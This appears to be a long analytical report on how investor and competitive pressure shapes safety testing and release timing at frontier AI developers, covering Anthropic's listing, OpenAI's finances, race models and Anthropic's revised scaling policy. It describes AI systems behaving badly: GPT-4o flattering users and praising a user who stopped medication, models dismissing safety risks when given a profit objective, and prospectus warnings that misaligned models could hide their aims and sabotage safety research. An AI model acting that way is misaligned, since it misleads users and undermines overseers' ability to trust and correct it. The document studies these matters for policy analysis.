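Sales growth depends on new models. Anthropic told investors that its growth came from model and product releases. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who pay by usage and can quickly switch some of their work to a rival. Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown partly to a run of models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

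The release date determines how long testers have, because much of the testing has to wait until the model is nearly finished. Suppose a company promises customers a model on June 1 and plans to finish training it on April 1. If training runs five weeks late and the launch date stays the same, testing time falls from two months to less than four weeks, without anyone deciding that testing matters less. Frequent releases also spread the same testers over more models.

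### Could Anthropic afford a delay?

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. The share sales added about $117.6 billion, and together these could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over. Its revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If holding back a model for three months cost the company a rise of that size, it would lose about 2% of the money available. The cost could be higher, since customers who leave may not return, but the company would survive. It can therefore afford a delay more easily than the company with a funding deadline in the release-or-test example.

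A delay could cost investors far more through a fall in the share price than it would cost the company in revenue. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. At a $1 trillion valuation, a 5% fall would cost investors $50 billion, about nine times the lost revenue calculated above. Graham and colleagues found that executives sacrifice long-term value to avoid this kind of reaction. Anthropic now faces this pressure every quarter, although its founders' votes and a trust that elects most of its directors give it some protection.

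Someone also has to be willing to order the delay. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate, and in some cases the board and the trust must approve them too. The chief executive also answers to investors for revenue. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including its effect on staff pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has no practical power to delay.

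### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI depends more heavily on new funding. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, though the two companies may not adjust their figures in the same way.

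By the end of November OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In October 2025 Reuters had reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

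A company that spends more than it earns, like one with a funding deadline, has to persuade investors to keep funding it. A delayed model or a quarter without growth makes that harder. The pressure comes from the shortfall, so it exists whether or not the company's shares are publicly traded.

### What staff shareholdings add

Frontier developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An engineer with 50,000 shares worth $83 each holds $4.15 million in shares, and would lose $415,000 if a delayed launch cut the price by 10%. Someone who finds a fault the week before a launch may therefore have to report it to colleagues who would all lose money if the launch were delayed.

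Shares affect the incentives of everyone in the company, not only the few people who would earn a sales bonus. In the multitask model's terms, shares reward staff for whatever investors can see, and investors can see a launch more easily than a careful test.

Shares can also encourage caution. Someone who must hold them for years has a reason to avoid an accident that would ruin the company. Staff who have become rich risk less by resigning or arguing with their managers. Many Anthropic employees plan to give shares away, and the company's third-quarter costs included $2 billion for a scheme that matches their donations. These employees still have a reason to want a higher share price, because their charities would receive more.

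Anthropic began as a small group of researchers worried about AI and now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety, joined a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. We cannot tell from this how much the shares themselves changed anyone's behaviour, because the company's size, staff and products changed at the same time.

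### What Anthropic tells its investors

Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so companies tend to list every danger they can think of. The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus contained 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the document. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

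*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. A catastrophe could do more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, in which case most of the loss would fall on other people.

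Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company may postpone a model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use if tests show dangerous abilities. Anthropic also warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

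Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought all this was too mild. In his reading, Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", as well as how much it would be willing to pay for safety. He noted that the company mentions the threat to humanity's existence only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine matter. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

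Mowshowitz also saw a tension in the business plan. He thought the plan centred on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, and reported that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company is therefore telling investors that its success depends on handing more of its research to models, after warning them that misaligned models could damage that research.

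Much of the risk section concerns ordinary threats such as competition and regulation, so its length does not refute Mowshowitz. But a prospectus is poor evidence of what a company believes, because its lawyers want to include every risk and its bankers want to sell shares. Strengthening either of the two statements as Mowshowitz wanted would have made the shares harder to sell.

The warnings may still make a delay easier to defend, because investors who bought shares after reading that safety could reduce revenue have less reason to complain when it does. But a general warning does not commit the company to accept any particular cost.

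Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, raised a different objection, that the filing covers harms only as they might become a cost to Anthropic. It does not count the harm to outsiders themselves, such as doctors who lose their skills by relying on an algorithm. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover these societal risks, which fall outside a prospectus's purpose of dealing with risks to the institution.

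### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic argues that safety and profit can support each other. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The argument is strongest for business customers. A bank that lets an AI agent handle accounts will lose money if the agent leaks data or follows a fraudster's instructions, so it should be willing to pay more for a model that does neither. The developer then earns a return on its safety work.

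The injury studies give this some support, since workplaces were safer where buyers checked safety records and where companies had more cash. A well-funded developer can pay for more testers, more computing power for safety research and the occasional delay. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it listed safety research first among the uses of the money, followed by more computing power and wider sales.

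But customers pay for the safety that protects them. The bank has little financial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger design a weapon, and it may have no way to check. The argument is therefore strong for reliability and data security but much weaker for harm to third parties, which is the externality. More cash is also less clearly good for safety in AI than in a factory, where it can replace old machines, because a frontier developer can also use it to train a more dangerous model.

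### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision at a frontier developer concerns a fairly small update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the old version the next day.

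OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The account did not mention any warning before the release.

The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave much more detail on May 2. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

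Before the release OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new version's behaviour:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the problem for some time.
- In a trial that gave the update to a small share of users (an A/B test), people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before it goes out, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

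OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try new versions early and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

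Neither account mentions revenue or a deadline. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* reported that users in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that this helped get the update approved over the objections of staff who had tried it. Daily use matters to a company that sells subscriptions and has to show investors growth. Financial pressure could plausibly have influenced the decision, but the published evidence does not establish that anyone at OpenAI approved the update to increase revenue.

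The accounts do show that OpenAI gave more weight to what it could measure, such as the percentage of satisfied users, than to an expert's unease. The Challenger engineers faced a similar problem when they had to prove that the cold was dangerous, but their charts were not convincing. In both cases, the launch would go ahead unless the people with doubts could prove they were right.

The release can also be seen as an honest mistake. The warning was vague, and OpenAI could undo a software update within days, so releasing the product and fixing it later was more reasonable than it would be for an aircraft. That defence is weaker for users in a mental health crisis, who could come to harm in those days. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

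### Shorter tests and delayed releases

Reporters had already found signs that OpenAI was spending less time on testing. The company tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Employees told *The Washington Post* that they had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date for the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They also said that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners.

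In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Some testers of the model o3 had less than a week. Her sources blamed competition and the wish to release quickly. A GPT-4 tester told her that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

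That answer is partly convincing, because an automated test can do in an hour what once took a team a week. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a crude measure of how thorough it was. But automated tests check for known problems, and people need time to find the ones nobody expected. The GPT-4o update got through testing because nobody had written a test for sycophancy.

Companies have also accepted delays. The clearest documented case of 2026 comes from Anthropic's prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. In April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations.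 At OpenAI, Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. The company released it that August.

These delays cost the companies less than they might seem to. A stolen model would be a disaster for Anthropic's business as well as a danger to others, so the company and the public both had an interest in preventing theft. OpenAI gave its open-weight model away, so waiting a few weeks cost it little revenue. Restricting Mythos Preview was more expensive, since Anthropic gave up a general release of its strongest model. However, it could still charge the chosen customers, and it gained a reputation for restraint. All three cases are still evidence against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure.

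A fourth case is a release that Anthropic was only considering. In September 2026, three sources told reporters that the company might release a new model before its listing to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. If the sources were right, managers considered the rival's success and the coming share sale when they discussed the timing, but that does not mean they planned to shorten the tests.

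### Did money cause these decisions?

The published accounts show that the pressure exists and that OpenAI favoured speed in some decisions, but the claim that the pressure caused those decisions is an inference.

Competition, ambition or a sincere belief that people benefit from getting better models sooner could have led to the same choices. A non-profit laboratory that wanted to be first might have rushed GPT-4o too. Former employees who speak to reporters are often those who disagreed with the company, and companies' own accounts leave out embarrassing motives. Boeing's records were more revealing because they included internal messages.

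The statistical methods used to study factories and nursing homes are hard to apply to AI companies. Cohn and Wardlaw could compare thousands of workplaces whose owners had suddenly gained or lost cash, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, all growing at once, and no agency counts the harm their models cause. A public record of each model's planned and actual testing time, with the reason for any change, would be a useful start. Researchers could then check whether tests became shorter before funding rounds or after a rival's launch.

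### Telling language models to pursue profit

Researchers can randomly assign language models to financial pressure, which they cannot do with companies. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models in the role of financial assistant at an invented company that makes cleaning products. Each had to review a document and advise the finance chief and the board. The test is relevant to organisations that use AI, since many of them give such assistants a description of the company's goals.

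The documents contained warning signs that a competent reviewer could have taken as serious or harmless. In one, accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In another, near misses were several times more common on the third shift than on the others. In the third, a product's irritation score was on the border between two hazard classes. In every case, an expert at the company offered a reassuring explanation.

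In So's experiment, only one paragraph of the instructions varied. A control group had no such paragraph. A second group received the objective of maximising profitability and a reminder neither to raise the alarm over routine variation nor to miss serious risks. A third received the same objective and a description of the costs of both mistakes. The experiment ran each combination of eight models, three documents and three sets of instructions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three language models, including one of the eight tested, classified the answers, and two people checked a sample of 100.

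The profit objective raised the share of answers that accepted the reassuring explanation by 6.8 percentage points, while the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The changes were smaller when the instructions also spelled out the consequences of both mistakes. The share accepting the explanation then rose by 5.4 points, and the share recommending telling the board fell to 66.0%. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning mentioned the danger, but the models more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it and rated the same facts as less severe.

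Another 3,240 trials on four of the models omitted the reminder about false alarms and missed risks. The table shows how much each objective changed the share of answers that dismissed the risk, compared with no objective.

| Objective | Change in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
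| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the objective had no effect. The safety objective made almost no difference, so the shift does not come from just adding another instruction. So also argued that a model which merely followed instructions should have become more cautious when told to pursue safety, and that the lack of change is a sign of misalignment. That argument is less secure, because the models may have treated the task as a safety review from the start, in which case an instruction to care about safety would add nothing. The similar results for growth, efficiency and sound judgment also suggest that a general business framing matters, not just profit.

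The size of the shift varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. With only eight models, the main result is sensitive to how the analysis accounts for these differences, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of So's five checks (p = 0.060). A separate test in five other industries found a larger average shift of 12 points, but the shift was significant in only two of those industries individually.

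The models are also smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, and each was given a single document about a fictional company. When a danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it regardless of its instructions. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer before answering.

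## Competition between developers and promises to pause

A developer with plenty of money may still refuse to delay a release because a rival could release first. If every developer reasons this way, all of them take risks that each would rather avoid. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions. It withdrew the promise in 2026, partly because it did not expect its rivals to pause too.

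### Two companies in a race

This illustration uses invented figures. Two companies are trying to build the same powerful AI system, and each can work carefully or fast. The winner receives a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is a catastrophe, each company loses 500, whether or not it joined the race. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both companies are careful, 6% if one is fast and 10% if both are. Companies that work at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time.

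If both are careful, each expects 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 = 49 from the prize and a loss of 0.02 × 500 = 10 from a possible catastrophe, which leaves 39. If only one goes fast, it expects 0.94 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.06 × 500 = 45.2, and the careful one expects 0.94 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.06 × 500 = −11.2. If both go fast, each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = −5. A company that stays out cannot win the prize but still bears the danger the other creates.

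| The company's choice | Payoff if the other is careful | Payoff if the other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 39 | −11.2 |
| Fast | 45.2 | −5 |
| Stay out | −10 | −30 |

Going fast gives the best result in both columns, so both companies race. Each then expects to lose 5 when it could have expected to gain 39. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If one company left the race, its rival would have no reason to hurry, since the rival could expect 88 by being careful and only 64 by going fast. But the company that left would still expect to lose 10, compared with 5 if it raced.

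The result depends on the numbers. Going fast adds 26.2 to a company's expected prize and 20 to its expected loss from a catastrophe. If each company lost more than 655 in a catastrophe, or if a fast company beat a careful one only 70% of the time, both would choose to be careful.

A promise to be careful would not help if only one company made it. The other would still go fast, and the company that kept its promise would have an expected loss of 11.2 instead of 5. The two would have to promise together, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

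These companies take at least some account of the danger, because their own speed adds to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at many kinds of mental work. In this race, the harm from a catastrophe does not affect a company's decision. If a company expects the same danger whoever wins, the danger gives it no reason to let a rival win.

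### How more competitors change the race

Real companies can choose from many speeds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

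When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In the model, reaching AGI is worthwhile on average for a firm, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative value on average, but firms race anyway. This is worse than the two-company example, where the winner still gains 40 on average. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could help explain why some AI leaders warn publicly about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it.

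The effect of limiting firms' resources, for example by restricting their access to computing power, also depends on the critical number. In the model, a limit always delays AGI. If there are more firms than the critical number, the limit also makes AGI safer when it arrives. If there are fewer, it makes AGI more dangerous, because firms would have spent some of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. To apply this advice, a government would have to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number.

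In this model, a promise to go slowly can help even if only one firm makes it. Its competitors have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The lone promise failed in the two-company example because each company had only two speeds and gained the same amount from going fast whatever the other did. Firms that can adjust their speed by degrees may slow down a little when a rival does, but they have to believe the rival's promise. A related model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, suggests that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do.

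Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a cautious public project could make the AI race safer by encouraging private firms to slow down. He said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### When competition rewards safety

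Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies with customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. Both the agency and the supplier can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training.

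An agency's cost per sale in Tsoy's model is a + b/N^β. N is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of errors, and β measures how quickly data reduces them. If each unit of data costs λ, the agency's best choice is

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises.

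A is larger for a single agency than for the industry as a whole. An agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The difference is a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each agency then wants about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

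However, more competitors do not always mean more safety. Each agency sells less as others enter the market, so it has less profit to protect. With the same values of γ and β, going from two agencies to five cuts the amount of data each one wants by about 17%.

The supplier may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and keeps only part of the benefit. If its subscription gives it half of the benefit, and its data is only moderately useful for the agencies' own tasks, it might collect about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more data together, but they can't do so when each one bargains separately.

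Tsoy's agencies behave differently from the firms in the AGI race mainly because each agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, so safety gives it an advantage over its rivals. An AGI catastrophe harms careful and careless firms alike. The two-company race would end if a company that went fast also had to bear the extra 20 in expected catastrophe losses it imposes on its rival, because going fast would then add 40 to its expected losses and only 26.2 to its gains.

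The rewards also differ, because the agencies compete for shares of a continuing market, whereas an AGI developer stands to gain enormously from being first. Tsoy assumes that no agency can drive the others out. Safety training costs an agency money but doesn't slow it down, while an AGI developer has to divert resources to safety that it could have used to move faster.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that errors do to customers. Agencies that spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits may therefore still spend less than is best for the public.

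A frontier developer is in both situations. It supplies AI systems to businesses like the travel agencies, and it races other developers to build better ones. According to both models, it may spend too little on safety, even if the businesses that use its systems spend plenty.

### How dangerous experts think racing is

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to gain an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

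The experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 16.6% probability of causing catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate fell to 7% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. These percentages do not measure the chance of human extinction or the chance that companies will race. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of them set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths.

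The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so most of the ratings for racing between AI developers may have come from people who study it. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to each choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, racing was not among the five most common choices.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest for any risk. Experts may think racing is relatively easy to control, or the estimate may have fallen so far only because it started high. Saeri and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they did not define the pragmatic efforts, so the experts had to imagine them.

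The experts also gave an 18.0% probability of catastrophic harm from the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI. Any plan to make the race safer by reducing the number of developers might increase this danger, which the experts rated about as highly as the danger from the race.

### Anthropic's original promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from any company. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft.

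Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

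The promise had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate the danger.

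Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would lead staff to develop safeguards faster by making them treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic developed better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) to meet the ASL-3 standard, and put the standard's safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and by early 2026 a total of 11 other companies had done so. This is some evidence that competitors respond to a promise, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts. But publishing a framework costs a developer much less than stopping work, and no developer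 had yet tested how its rivals would respond to a pause.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic released version 3 of the policy on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No such promise |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
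| Protection against theft by hostile states | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | One threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically faster progress | One threshold, for squeezing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

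Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, non-binding goals.

The earlier policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. Version 3 starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the two-company example, Version 3 is like a promise to be careful only if the other company is careful too.

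### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It had hoped that governments would act by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company may also be unable to achieve some of those safeguards. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

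The two-company example supports part of this argument, since the company that is careful alone does worst of all those that stay in the race. But every developer can say that its rivals are less responsible. Although they cannot all be right, if they all believe it, each has a reason to go faster.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, did not think the prisoner's dilemma described the industry. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer that they all slow down, but Karnofsky believed that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, a lone promise to pause would mainly help the companies that care least about safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, all the firms fear a catastrophe, and when one slows down, its rivals do too.

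The other reason was that the policy itself created a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, so staff had a reason to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to reach such conclusions, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

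The thresholds were also harder to judge than Anthropic had expected, so this pressure could influence its decisions more. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced the stronger safeguards while it was unsure, which it could do at a reasonable cost at ASL-3. Being cautious about a threshold that required a long pause would have cost far more.

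This second problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, because most companies want to avoid the financial cost of a pause. Besides removing the penalty, another possible remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### What GovAI's authors and other critics said

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Retaining the promise and then using the clause would have given Anthropic another bad incentive, to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow.

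They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. No other frontier developer was publishing its reasoning in this structured way.

Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny, and pausing would have shown that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. Other companies could also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

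Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more promises without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They added that if the real obstacle is a lack of coordination, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

People who had relied on the promise were angrier. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. They accepted that the company would adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but they saw the loss of the pause as a broken promise. Some also argued that a commitment isn't real if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and had failed to correct it.

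Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and he took significant responsibility for the change in version 3. He replied that a new kind of policy was bound to change a lot and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also thought that waiting to make the change until a threshold was about to force a pause would have sent a worse message to other companies.

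The critics' complaint also matters for future promises. A promise to go slowly can change what rivals do only if they believe it, and they have less reason to believe a company that has withdrawn one before.

### Reporting a threshold after the change

If the threat of a pause discouraged staff from reporting danger, removing that threat should have made the company more willing to report it. The threshold for automated research offers a partial test. Version 3 defines it as Anthropic had defined the higher of its two earlier thresholds. Reaching it now commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, but not to pause.

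METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

The next report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

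METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had given in private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

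METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

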